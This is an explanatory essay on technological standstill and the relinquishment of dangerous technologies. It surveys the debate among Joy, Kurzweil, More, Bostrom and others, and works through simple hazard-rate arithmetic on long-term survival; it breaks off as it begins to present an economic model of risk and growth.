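# Holding technology still: Full Stop, Steady State and the relinquishment of dangerous technologies

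## What would it mean for technology to stand still?

A technological standstill is a condition in which a society's technology stops changing for a long time. Writers on the far future treat it as one possible course of history, alongside extinction, collapse and continued growth. Some people also argue that humanity should stop inventing, or at least stop inventing certain things, because they fear that a future invention could kill everyone. The best-known appeal dates from 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy asked researchers to give up dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Campaigners today focus more narrowly on superintelligence, meaning an AI system that would far surpass the best human minds in virtually every field.

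The danger they have in mind is called existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002) for any risk of wiping out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or of drastically and permanently reducing its potential. This definition is a problem for anyone who wants a permanent standstill, which might itself reduce that potential drastically.

### Know-how, and two names for holding it still

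Technology, in this debate, is the stock of what people know how to make and do. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, describes it as "instrumentally useful culturally-transmissible information", which includes language, sorting algorithms and double-entry bookkeeping. A farmer's tractor is therefore capital, while the technology is the information people need to build another one. Bostrom refers to technological development rather than "progress" because more capability need not make anything better.

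Technology is stationary when what a society can make and do neither grows nor shrinks over a long period. The society could double its tractors or scrap half of them, but it could not design a better tractor or forget how to cast an engine block. Know-how that nobody writes down or practises is lost when the people who have it die, so a society that only stopped inventing might see its technology decline.

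The names "Steady State" and "Full Stop" for a world in which technology stands still go back at least to June 2009, when the philosopher and transhumanist Max More published a short essay, *Singularity and Surge Scenarios*. Transhumanists want to use technology to take human beings past their present biological limits. More thought that arguments about the future had narrowed to whether superintelligence would soon arrive, and he drew up a grid of ten futures to widen them. The grid has five degrees of change, from the reversal of technological progress to runaway acceleration, each with a voluntary and an authoritarian version. He called the second degree "Stationary". In its voluntary version, Steady State, everyone somehow agrees to keep existing technology and develop nothing new. In its authoritarian version, Full Stop, people are compelled to keep technology at a fixed level.

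Used loosely, the terms Full Stop and Steady State do not specify who or what holds technology still. Full Stop is the scenario in which technological development stops entirely. A software company brings a program to a Full Stop when it ends work on it and releases no further versions, regardless of what happens to the copies still running. Steady State is the scenario in which people maintain and replace technology at a roughly fixed level, as a household does when it replaces each worn-out washing machine with the same model.

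Relinquishment is a decision not to develop a technology, or to give up an existing one, because of its dangers. For example, parents relinquish a gun when they get rid of it because a child might find it. Broad relinquishment gives up whole fields of research, such as nanotechnology, while fine-grained relinquishment gives up particular dangerous designs or uses and lets the rest of the field continue. Neither has to halt all technology. More treats Joy's proposal as a partial version of a stationary world, and adds that a more thorough attempt to remove the roots of dangerous technologies would have to move technology partly backwards. He also counts some Amish communities as partial cases, but cautions that most Amish will adopt a new device if it fits their way of life.

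### What a standstill is not

John Stuart Mill devoted a chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) to "the stationary state", in which capital and population stop growing. Earlier economists had dreaded this state, but Mill thought it might be a considerable improvement on the world he lived in. He expected invention to continue, although readers sometimes take him for an early advocate of fixed technology. He argued that the industrial arts could advance as successfully as ever, and that improvements would shorten people's labour instead of only adding to wealth, as they had before.

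Herman Daly, the ecological economist who revived the idea in *Steady-State Economics* (1977), likewise wanted to keep the stock of people and artefacts constant and to sustain both with a low flow of materials and energy. His principles leave knowledge and design free to improve, so an economy run on them could produce an engineered plague or a superintelligence without breaking them. Conversely, an economy with stationary technology can still grow for a time by adding workers, land and machines of existing designs. More conflates a steady-state economy with stationary technology when he predicts that extreme environmentalists, given their way, might produce a Full Stop that he names "Hard Green". Capping the use of resources would not by itself require a government to forbid anyone to learn anything.

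*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) uses "steady state" in a further sense, contrasting it with worlds of exponential growth and stagnation. In its steady state, innovations and bottlenecks roughly balance, so development speeds up at some times and slows down at others but never stands still for long.

A moratorium, unlike a standstill, is meant to end at a date or when some condition is met, as when a town refuses building permits until it has enlarged the sewage works. How long a halt lasts can change what kind of event it is. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom classed even a worldwide "dark age" as an endurable misfortune, provided that it passed. Advocates of differential technological development want to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones so that the protection comes first, while technology as a whole keeps advancing.

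### Exhaustion, compulsion and choice

Lists of possible futures differ over what causes technology to stop, and their labels do not always make the cause clear. In Bostrom's 2002 list, "technological arrest" refers to difficulty rather than policy. The step to a "posthuman" world, one that technology has changed out of recognition, proves so hard that humanity never manages it. Bostrom classed this as a "crunch", a future in which human life goes on but never gets past that step. In another crunch, a disaster destroys existing technology, and the survivors cannot rebuild it because their ancestors used up the easily mined coal, oil and metals.

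Technology could stand still because ideas run out. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), which proposes modest alien technology as a reason astronomers have found no trace of other civilisations, argues that development must eventually reach a fundamental limit. It gives only weak evidence that a slowdown has already begun. Growth in the performance of the 500 fastest supercomputers has flattened, and solving the remaining puzzles in physics, such as the nature of dark matter, would not obviously lead to new machines. The paper acknowledges that the slowdown may be temporary.

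In 2009, Bostrom gave reasons to doubt that difficulty alone would keep humanity near its present level. The laws of physics appear to permit a posthuman condition, which he defined by features such as a life expectancy above 500 years or a population above a trillion. If reaching it took a long series of hard but feasible steps, the difficulty would only delay it. To prevent it permanently, the necessary systems would have to be so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build them by trial and error or test them in parts. This would also have to be true of every route, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence.

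In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (2007) described how technology could stall without any physical barrier. He defined the Singularity as the moment when technology creates, or turns us into, beings that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect. In his scenario, nobody ever learns to write the software for it. Large automation projects fail more and more spectacularly, buyers lose interest in faster chips that no program can exploit, and manufacturers slow their schedules. Research in materials science then stagnates too, partly because it had relied on each new generation of computers. Vinge called the early years of this world the "Age of Failed Dreams". The standstill is only partial, since data storage and entertainment keep improving for some time after the rest has stalled.

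Bostrom's 2002 list treats compulsion separately. In this scenario, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world, and its government uses advanced surveillance or mind control to make itself immune to revolt. Such a government would be a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-making agency that can enforce its decisions everywhere. Bostrom added that some other static social order might also halt progress, and pointed to the many places where progress has stood still or retreated for long periods. Those cases fit the scheme badly, because a society's institutions can stifle invention even when nobody has ordered it and nobody has run out of ideas.

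The harshest picture of a forced halt is the "Stagnation" scenario in *From Heaven to Doomsday* (2006), seven sketches of the twenty-first century by Mike Treder, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. Opponents of science, from creationists to radical environmentalists, essentially stop development. Most countries persecute researchers, and some jail or kill them. Famine and disease follow, then economic crises, civil wars and finally nuclear wars, and by 2100 conditions resemble those of the nineteenth century. In Treder's gentler and odder "Status Quo" scenario, humanity builds a superintelligence that leaves and takes its discoveries with it, perhaps to keep the most dangerous knowledge from humans. People carry on much as before, centuries or millennia away from catching up.

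The remaining possibility is that people choose to stop advancing technology. More's Steady State depends entirely on this choice, and Bostrom considered it in 2009 as the last of his possible explanations for a "plateau", a permanent levelling-off of technology below the posthuman level. (The EA Forum entry *Long-term future* describes the plateau as a level beyond which no further advance is feasible, which leaves out this possibility.) He saw four difficulties. Enough people would have to become unwilling to continue; every country and underground group would have to comply; the policy would have to last for tens of thousands of years; and any surveillance or mind-control technology powerful enough to secure these three conditions might change human life so deeply that the result would no longer count as a plateau.

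*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) describes ten scenarios meant to help astronomers imagine what they might detect. In one, only some people choose to limit technology. Opponents of technology restore the Earth to a pristine state under "self-imposed limits to growth", while its supporters expand through orbital and deep space. Earth might look like a Steady State, but humanity's technology as a whole would not stand still.

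### How likely, and for how long

More called Steady State "quite implausible", though slightly less so in a remote age when science has nothing left to discover. He found Full Stop more plausible, and cited western Europe between about 500 and 1000 as something very close to it. His judgement depends heavily on that example, for which he gave no evidence.

Bostrom thought a crunch of any kind much less probable than sudden extinction, but said the question would deserve another look if development slowed substantially. In 2009 he split the plateau into two cases. He called stasis near the present level implausible, because it would mean that humanity had reached its final condition in the middle of exceptionally rapid change. He calculated that if the world economy kept the pace of the previous half-century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost fifty times richer by 2100.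 That objection does not apply to a plateau reached after considerable further growth, but he still judged one relatively unlikely. The growth figures show how sharply a standstill would break with the trend, but they are weaker evidence against a deliberate halt, which would be intended to break it.

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "status quo trajectories" from catastrophe, technological transformation and expansion into space. What stays the same in a status quo trajectory might be the state of civilisation, its rate of change, or even the rate at which that rate changes. Technology could therefore advance steadily for ever within one. Baum and colleagues note that "stasis may be unlikely", and they exclude only radical changes in the state of civilisation or its underlying trends. They doubt that even this broad class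 of futures can persist over millions, billions and trillions of years, largely because of astronomical processes. On that scale, ten thousand years of fixed technology would be a short period.

Vinge still regarded the Singularity as the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, but he asked what might happen over tens of thousands of years if it never came. In his "Golden Age", population declines peacefully and living standards become high everywhere, with some growth in power and numbers over the very long run. In his "Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly collapses in disasters and recovers. He found the Wheel much more plausible because of natural disasters and the destructiveness of human weapons, though he admitted that "we know almost nothing about such cycles". He also feared a return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. If he is right, civilisation would continue to rise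 and fall after invention ended.

Treder gave no probabilities and expected the real century to blend several of his scenarios. His Stagnation scenario is unstable because billions more people are born while the means of feeding them no longer improve, a reason he only partly states. The halt to invention therefore lowers living standards, which leads to war. The argument would be weaker if population also stopped growing.

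Anyone who proposes a standstill faces two questions. The first is whether people can hold technology at the chosen level, despite rivals who would gain by moving ahead and the slow loss of skills. The second is whether doing so is desirable. Technology held at a fixed level keeps the dangers of that level, including state risks, which accumulate for as long as the world stays as it is. A standstill also means losing the benefits of later inventions. In a later paper Bostrom listed "permanent stagnation", in which civilisation "fails to reach technological maturity", among the existential catastrophes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) leaves that scenario out, partly to avoid a dispute over what counts as a suboptimal future. Someone who thinks that human life at its present level is good enough, and could stay so for a very long time, has no obvious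 reason to accept Bostrom's classification.

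## What have advocates of relinquishment proposed, and how were they answered?

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000), chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, appealed to governments as well as researchers for relinquishment. His appeal covered only genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (by which he meant building materials and machines from individual atoms and molecules). He did not call for a Full Stop, and he credited the Industrial Revolution with improving everyone's life and expected genetic engineering to treat most diseases. His unease began with a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thought that people would become robots or merge with them.

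### Why Joy singled out three fields

Joy's argument starts with copying. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered microbe can reproduce, and so could a robot or a molecular machine if someone gave it the means. If a machine and all its copies each made a new copy every hour, there would be about 17 million of them after a day, provided their materials held out. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and knew runaway copying there as a nuisance that disables machines, but he feared far worse in the physical world. The extreme case is "gray goo", a mass of tiny replicators that consumes the biosphere, and he thought a simple laboratory accident could release it.

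Joy thought the new technologies could let individuals and small groups cause destruction on a scale previously possible only for states. A nuclear weapon requires rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to require large facilities, but he expected the new technologies to require little beyond knowledge, which anyone can copy. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", and illustrated it with Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist goes mad after the murder of his family and releases a disease that kills selectively.

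Nobody seemed able to stop developing these technologies. Governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, but companies were developing these technologies for profit, through small advances that each looked sensible. Joy drew a lesson from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Its physicists had feared that Hitler would build one first, yet they kept working after Germany surrendered, which Joy attributed mostly to momentum.

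Joy rejected two alternatives to relinquishment. The first was to flee into space, but he argued that most people would stay behind and the emigrants might take the problem with them. The second was to build shields, such as the artificial immune system that the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed for hunting down dangerous replicators. Joy replied that this system could attack the biosphere, and that work on any such defence would have side effects at least as dangerous as the original threat. He supported the claim about side effects mainly with Arthur C. Clarke's remarks about missile defence. That claim is too sweeping, since a vaccine is a defence and is usually far less dangerous than the disease.

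That left relinquishment, which Joy described as limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". It is unclear how much research this would end. His critics took him to be proposing broad relinquishment, and a limit on knowledge does reach further than a ban on weapons. But he also referred to giving up "certain" technologies within the three fields, and he thought golden rice, which engineers had modified to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing. He never said which genetics research should stop and which should continue.

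His requests to governments and scientists were more definite. He wanted governments to build on the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and on the example of the United States, which had abandoned biological weapons without waiting for other countries. He also wanted them to cut the world's nuclear arsenals to about 100 weapons, which he thought would remove the threat of extinction from nuclear weapons. He wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction, and report colleagues who broke the rules, even if they would suffer greatly for it.

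Joy admitted that checking compliance would be difficult. Inspection is harder the more closely forbidden work resembles permitted work. In 1945 the military and commercial uses of nuclear technology were reasonably separate, and instruments could detect the radioactivity from a test. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics have no such division. Joy therefore wanted a verification system like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale. It would cover company laboratories and computer networks, with new protection for intellectual property so that firms would tolerate the openness. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. The biological convention is a poor model for such a system because it has no inspection body.

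### Kurzweil: give up designs and keep the fields

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepted most of Joy's account of the dangers. He often defended Joy against people who thought self-replicating machines were impossible, and he expected that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. He disagreed with Joy over what he called the "granularity" of relinquishment.

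Kurzweil argued against giving up whole fields because their benefits and dangers are closely entangled. The biotechnology that could produce a plague had already produced human insulin and better treatments for AIDS. Medicine advances with chemistry, physics and computing, so he argued that nobody can cut out a dangerous field and leave the rest of science intact. Kurzweil took his clearest statement of this point from Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who drew the opposite conclusion and wanted to abolish industrial technology. Nanotechnology would be especially hard to isolate because miniaturisation leads to it, and people were pursuing it in many unconnected projects for different reasons.

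Joy had conceded the promise of all three fields before Kurzweil wrote. Joy argued that people's material needs are limited and that near-immortality is not worth a higher risk of extinction. This is a fair reply to Kurzweil's hopes of radically longer life, but a much weaker one to the case Kurzweil stressed most, that of a cancer patient who would die without the research.

Kurzweil also predicted that a ban would drive work underground, where neither ethics nor regulation would restrain it. He thought the people who obeyed would lose their expertise, and only terrorists would have it. Joy's inspectors and whistleblowers are a partial answer, since anyone on the staff of a secret project might expose it, but a person working alone has no colleagues who could. But Kurzweil exaggerated when he wrote that underground development would continue "unimpeded". People who work in secret have trouble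 recruiting, buying equipment and learning from one another, and under a ban they could no longer rely on published results from everyone else.

Instead of a ban, he recommended fine-grained relinquishment, along with regulators, defences against particular technologies and computer-assisted surveillance. One of his examples of relinquishment was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology. Under the guideline, nanotechnologists would give up any physical device that can replicate in a natural environment. Another example was a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions for copying. In the "Broadcast Architecture", designed by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, a machine would have to get those instructions from a secure central server, whose operators could refuse to send them.

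Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that such defences can work. These viruses copy themselves and frightened people when they first appeared, but he estimated that the harm they do is much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of the computers they infect. He expected people to respond far more intensely to a replicator that could kill. They may, but programmers improved their defences through thousands of outbreaks that killed almost nobody, whereas the first release of a sufficiently lethal organism might leave no chance to learn.

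### More: a ban that only careful people obey

Max More, who named Steady State and Full Stop in his grid of futures, had already answered Joy in May 2000. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling".

The practical objection is that six billion people would never agree to forgo technologies that offered them both large benefits and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, so they could hardly expect to stop every company and hidden group from working on technologies that are neither. According to More, fine-grained relinquishment would help, but only among people willing to take part. He concluded that open societies should develop the new technologies faster, to gain the knowledge to defend themselves against everyone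 else. Joy had feared this kind of arms race, which he regarded as perhaps the greatest risk because it is very hard to end once it begins.

More compared Joy's reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and unbelief risks damnation. Relinquishment looks like a similarly good bet if it greatly reduces the chance of extinction and requires little sacrifice. More denied both conditions. He put the chance of a successful worldwide ban at practically zero, and he thought a partial ban would make disaster more likely by disarming responsible people.

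A short calculation shows where this argument is vulnerable. Let *c* be the chance of catastrophe if nobody attempts a ban, *a* the chance if a worldwide ban succeeds, and *b* the chance if only careful people comply. If the attempt succeeds with probability *s*, it reduces the danger only when

*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b* < *c*

If *c* were 20%, *a* 5% and *b* 25%, to use invented figures, the attempt would be worthwhile only if it had more than a 25% chance of success, and More would put that chance near zero. But if a partial ban also slows reckless developers, because they depend on the research and trained staff of careful ones, then *b* falls below *c*, and even an attempt that will probably fail reduces the danger. More's argument therefore depends on a partial ban increasing the danger, which he asserted but did not show.

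More also objected on ethical grounds that a ban would leave billions of people suffering from illness and hunger that the new technologies might relieve. He extended this argument to ageing, which he called the "serial extinction" of humanity, one person at a time. Even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, he would not necessarily favour it, since he found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate". The comparison with extinction is flawed because extinction, unlike death from old age, leaves nobody to succeed the dead. Anyone who cares about later generations will count that as a further loss, but More, at least in this passage, treats the two kinds of death alike.

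### Brown and Duguid: society has brakes

In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid objected to how both sides predict the future. They accused futurists of tunnel vision, of extrapolating a technology in isolation and leaving out the courts, markets, protest movements and professional bodies that change its course. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer expected uranium to power private homes and family rockets, and to dissolve nations and social classes. As late as 1974, experts predicted 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, but about 100 were running when Brown and Duguid wrote.

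Joy had described a world with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Brown and Duguid answered that the genetically modified crop industry had recently slowed down without any central authority ordering it to. In the late 1990s both enthusiasts and opponents had thought the crops unstoppable. Then European campaigners put legal and political obstacles in the way, Indian protesters attacked seed companies, and the biotechnology company Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Aventis had earned less than a million dollars from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with contaminated crops.

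Brown and Duguid also argued that nothing replicates on its own. A copying machine needs materials, energy and suitable conditions, and people can alter those conditions, as they did when they built sewers and isolated the sick. Merkle himself acknowledged that artificial replicators work only in carefully controlled environments. Thomas Malthus overlooked the role of conditions when he treated human reproduction as an iron law. His reasoning implied that the population would grow 256-fold by 2000, but it grew about sixfold. Brown and Duguid added that his error had helped justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century, and they feared that exaggerating the threat from technology could likewise become an excuse to curtail civil liberties.

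This is a good answer to Joy's pessimism about commerce but a much weaker one to his fear of small groups. Shoppers can refuse to buy modified maize, but a boycott cannot stop a hostile person from making a pathogen in private. Brown and Duguid reply that laboratories watch one another and share the knowledge needed for countermeasures, which again leaves out anyone who works alone. Their point about viruses is also limited. A virus that kills its hosts too quickly will stop spreading, but one that spreads before its victims fall ill can be both contagious and deadly.

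Their confidence about machines now looks misplaced. They judged computer science to be almost as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic competence or common sense of a five-year-old, but computer programs now converse fluently. They also reported that experts at a robotics conference in 2000 had rated the possibility of robots displacing human beings at zero on a scale of zero to five. Forecasters can evidently underestimate a technology by focusing on its present difficulties, just as they can overestimate it by extrapolating from a trend.

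### Walker's three courses

Nine years after Joy's article, the philosopher Mark Walker asked whether relinquishment or one of two alternatives gives civilisation the best chance of survival. He started from Joy's premise that more and more people will be able to do greater and greater harm. The first alternative, "steady as she goes", lets people re-engineer the world but not themselves. Unlike Steady State, it allows technology to keep advancing. The second alternative was transhumanism. First Things' *Saving Humanity One Chip at a Time* (2009) quotes Walker's definition of it as the view that people can and should change their biology for the better.

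Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, quotes Walker's case against relinquishment at length. Walker argued that complete safety from genetic engineering would require destroying its tools and knowledge as well as stopping new research. He compared this with the American prohibition of alcohol, which failed partly because the knowledge and simple equipment for brewing were everywhere. He added that every country would have to take part, and that none with advanced genetics would give it up without assurances that the others would too.

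Walker rejected "steady as she goes" because it ignores dual use, the potential of the same technology to serve peaceful and destructive ends. He took as its representative the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, who wanted to protect a shared human nature on which he thought equal rights depend. A rule against altering people would not stop someone from using ordinary biotechnology to make a plague. Walker traced the danger to stupidity and viciousness, so he favoured creating posthumans who would be more intelligent and more virtuous than present-day people.

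Verdoux made the same recommendation without the optimism and called it "rational capitulationism". Verdoux argued that transhumanism would make self-destruction more likely, but that the alternatives would make it even more likely. Verdoux also denied that technology had brought general progress, citing evidence that human health declined after the adoption of farming and in most places did not recover until the twentieth century. Meanwhile, the dangers had multiplied, from one or two categories of existential risk before 1945 to the 23 listed in Bostrom's 2002 paper. That comparison is weak because the count depends on how the categories are divided.

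Verdoux then argued for transhumanism by eliminating the alternatives. Bans on particular fields would add "nanohackers" to the amateurs already experimenting with DNA, and hidden laboratories might modify people in defiance of "steady as she goes". A return to hunting and gathering, which some primitivists advocate, would cause mass death because the planet could not feed its present population that way. Verdoux added that people with enhanced minds might manage dangerous technologies better.

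One weakness in Verdoux's elimination is that amateurs can experiment under every policy, including transhumanism, which would also give them more powerful tools and more published research to copy. To show that a ban is worse, Verdoux would have to show that it adds more danger from hidden work than it removes from open work, but the paper does not compare the two. Phil Torres, who wrote the paper as Verdoux, sounded more selective in *Rational Capitulationism* (Torres 2009), a short summary that recommends weighing the risks and benefits of specific interventions.

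A response to Walker in The New Atlantis, a journal often critical of transhumanism, called his argument close to a tautology: if people succeed in making wiser and better beings, those beings will behave more wisely and better. It also objected that posthumans might replace human civilisation instead of leading it to safety, and that humans might not recognise their idea of virtue, much as a cat does not understand that its owner limits its food for its own good. Walker had supposed that people were already near the limit of their capacity for evil, since they could soon destroy civilisation, but the response countered that advances in neuroscience might open up new forms of pain and degradation.

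A reader commenting beneath the article separates two claims that Walker had treated as one. People may need new technologies to deal with dangers that existing ones have created, which is a reason against broad relinquishment, but it does not follow that they need to redesign themselves. Someone could reject both relinquishment and transhumanism and work on vaccines instead.

### Protection first

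Bostrom had already recommended something of this kind, differential technological development, in 2002. He thought a ban on all development was unworkable, but he saw that people could still influence the order in which technologies arrive. In biotechnology, for example, governments would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible. His proposal requires both the delay that Joy had asked for and the faster defences that Kurzweil and More wanted, although Joy doubted the defences and Kurzweil and More expected little from a ban.

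Suppose that, at the present pace, someone will be able to make a new kind of pathogen in 20 years and researchers will have a reliable defence in 30, leaving the world exposed for ten years. If governments delay the pathogen by five years and bring the defence forward by six, the defence comes first and the world is never exposed. If they instead slow all research to half speed, the pathogen arrives after 40 years and the defence after 60, so the exposure begins later but lasts 20 years. A complete halt before year 20 would prevent this danger for as long as the halt lasted, but a halt at year 25 would leave the world exposed indefinitely.

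The proposal requires someone to know which technologies are protective. Verdoux thought it might help against dangers that people can anticipate, such as gray goo, but worried about dangers nobody foresees. For example, some early supporters of the petrol car expected it to reduce pollution by ridding the streets of horse manure, which it did, but they had no reason to foresee its effect on the climate.

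David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not know enough about its effects to say what they should change. By the time the effects are plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a government could have steered motorists towards electric cars at modest cost in 1900, but by the time it knew why it should, a century later, whole cities depended on petrol.

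The dilemma is a problem for both Joy and his critics. Joy wanted to act early because replicators might leave no second chance, but early action relies on forecasts, and one of his was badly wrong. He thought it quite likely that within 20 years engineers would build assemblers, machines able to make almost any product molecule by molecule, but they did not. Meanwhile, other nanotechnologists developed the tiny fatty particles that carry the active ingredient of the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, which a ban on the whole field might have prevented. Kurzweil and More would correct problems as they appeared, but they have no good answer if the first serious problem is irreversible.

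Collingridge himself advised preferring technologies whose faults people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. A machine that stops when it loses contact with its server meets that test better than one that carries its own instructions. So does a machine that quickly fails without some ingredient that is rare in nature, which More reports as another of Drexler's suggestions. Designers can also recognise self-replication before they know what harm it might do, which makes it a promising subject for an early rule.

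### Drawing the line in nanotechnology

Kurzweil's two examples can serve as such a rule: no device that can replicate in a natural environment, and no replicator that contains its own copying instructions. The table compares how these two bans and a ban on the whole field would apply to six imagined results.

| Result | Can it copy itself? | Fine-grained rule | Ban on the field |
|---|---|---|---|
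| Particle that carries a drug into a tumour | No | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Electronic circuit made of single molecules | No | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Machine that copies itself only in a factory, on instructions from a secure server | Yes | Allowed | Forbidden |
| The same factory machine with the instructions stored inside it | Yes | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Machine that copies itself outdoors from common materials | Yes | Forbidden | Forbidden |
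| Published computer design for the outdoor machine | No | Not covered | Forbidden |

Kurzweil's fine-grained rule keeps most of the medical and commercial value of the field, but it allows results that are very close to forbidden ones. An engineer who understands the factory machine might only need to add a memory to it, so a company could comply fully and still train the people who later break the rule. The published design is a larger problem, because the rule covers physical devices and Joy was worried about knowledge. A design that anyone can download is what he meant by an idea that nobody can put back in the box.

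The rule could also obstruct a defence. Verdoux mentions Kurzweil's plan for "blue goo", an army of police machines that would destroy gray goo. If the police machines had to multiply outdoors to keep up with their targets, the Foresight guideline would forbid them. A government that followed Bostrom's advice would want this protection in place before the danger arrived. It would have to decide whether to exempt a machine that Joy thought might attack the biosphere.

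Kurzweil's ban on self-contained replicators does not work for biology, because living cells carry their own copying instructions in their DNA. He noted that the Broadcast Architecture is impossible there, at least until nanotechnology can replace the DNA. The ban would end the current production of human insulin, one of his examples of what biotechnology had already achieved, because manufacturers make it in engineered microbes that reproduce in tanks. A fine-grained rule for biology would have to depend on what an organism can do, for instance by forbidding work that makes a dangerous virus spread more easily between people. Even that rule would block some useful research, because experiments on how a virus could become more contagious may also help vaccine makers identify which mutations to prepare for.

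## Would a world with fixed technology be safe and durable?

If every country agreed to stop developing technology and kept its promise, nobody would invent a new plague or a self-copying machine, but nuclear weapons, laboratory stocks of smallpox and asteroids would remain. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risk from transition risk. State risk builds up over time, like the risk of a crash for someone who drives to work every day on worn tyres. Transition risk arises once, in passing from one condition to another. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, calls this step risk and gives the creation of the first superintelligence as an example. A Full Stop avoids future transition risks but prolongs the state risks.

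### How danger accumulates

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If it has a constant value *h*, a civilisation survives one year with probability 1 − *h*, and *T* years with probability (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *T* times. When *h* is small, 1 − *h* is almost equal to exp(−*h*), where exp means a power of the number 2.718. The chance of surviving *T* years is therefore

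*S*(*T*) = exp(−*hT*)

At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, *hT* is 1 after 1,000 years, and the chance of survival is about 37%. After 10,000 years, *hT* is 10, and the chance of survival is about 0.005%, or 1 in 22,000. On average, the catastrophe would happen after 1,000 years.

The 0.1% figure comes from the economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate change, and later economists have often reused it. Stern needed a number for the chance that humanity would not survive to benefit from present spending, and he assumed this one without measuring it.

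Uncertainty about the hazard rate greatly affects the chance of surviving for long periods. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.2% a year or zero, the average is still 0.1%, but the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 50%, because a world with no hazard is certain to survive. Someone who proposes a very long standstill is therefore betting that the true rate is extremely low.

### The level at which people stop

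In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the survival formula in reverse, working from how long humans have survived to an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural hazards. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. If that risk had been 1 in 14,000 a year, the species would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. The longer record of the genus *Homo*, about two million years, suggests a rate below 1 in 870,000 a year. One objection is that only survivors can look back at their record, which might make any species seem safer than it was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this bias and found that it was unlikely to change their bounds much.

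Nobody has a comparable record for nuclear weapons. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord judged the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe within a century to be about 1 in 1,000, or roughly 1 in 100,000 a year. This is much lower than the chance of a nuclear war, because he thought some people would probably survive one. The table shows what each rate would mean if it stayed constant.

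| World | Hazard rate per year | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years | Survives 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards only, at the 2019 upper bound | 1 in 870,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 89% |
| Nuclear weapons only, at Ord's estimate | 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| All dangers, at Stern's assumed rate | 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% | Practically zero |

A society that stopped developing technology before it could build nuclear weapons would have a good chance of lasting 100,000 years. One that stops now might last as long or be gone in a thousand years, depending on how high the risk is, which experts can only guess.

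Ord's other estimates provide a strong argument for stopping. He put the total existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 6, mostly from technologies still to be developed, chiefly artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics. He put the combined risk from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 3 in 1,000. If those three dangers stayed constant, a world that had stopped in 2020 would have taken about 6,000 years to accumulate as much risk as Ord expected from one more century of development. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of stopping, because laboratories could already modify pathogens in 2020 and would have kept that ability.

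The hazard rate also depends on politics. Governments could dismantle their warheads without inventing anything. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, a commentary on the economic models discussed below, suggests that a civilisation could safely know how to make nuclear weapons if it never built any. But a government that knew how to build them could later decide to do so, and a permanent standstill would have to last through every such government.

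### Growing out of danger

The most developed case against a standstill on grounds of safety comes from two economists, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*. In their simplest model, the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology *A*. The chance that civilisation never suffers a catastrophe of its own making is

*S*∞ = exp(−∫ δ(*A*ₜ) d*t*)

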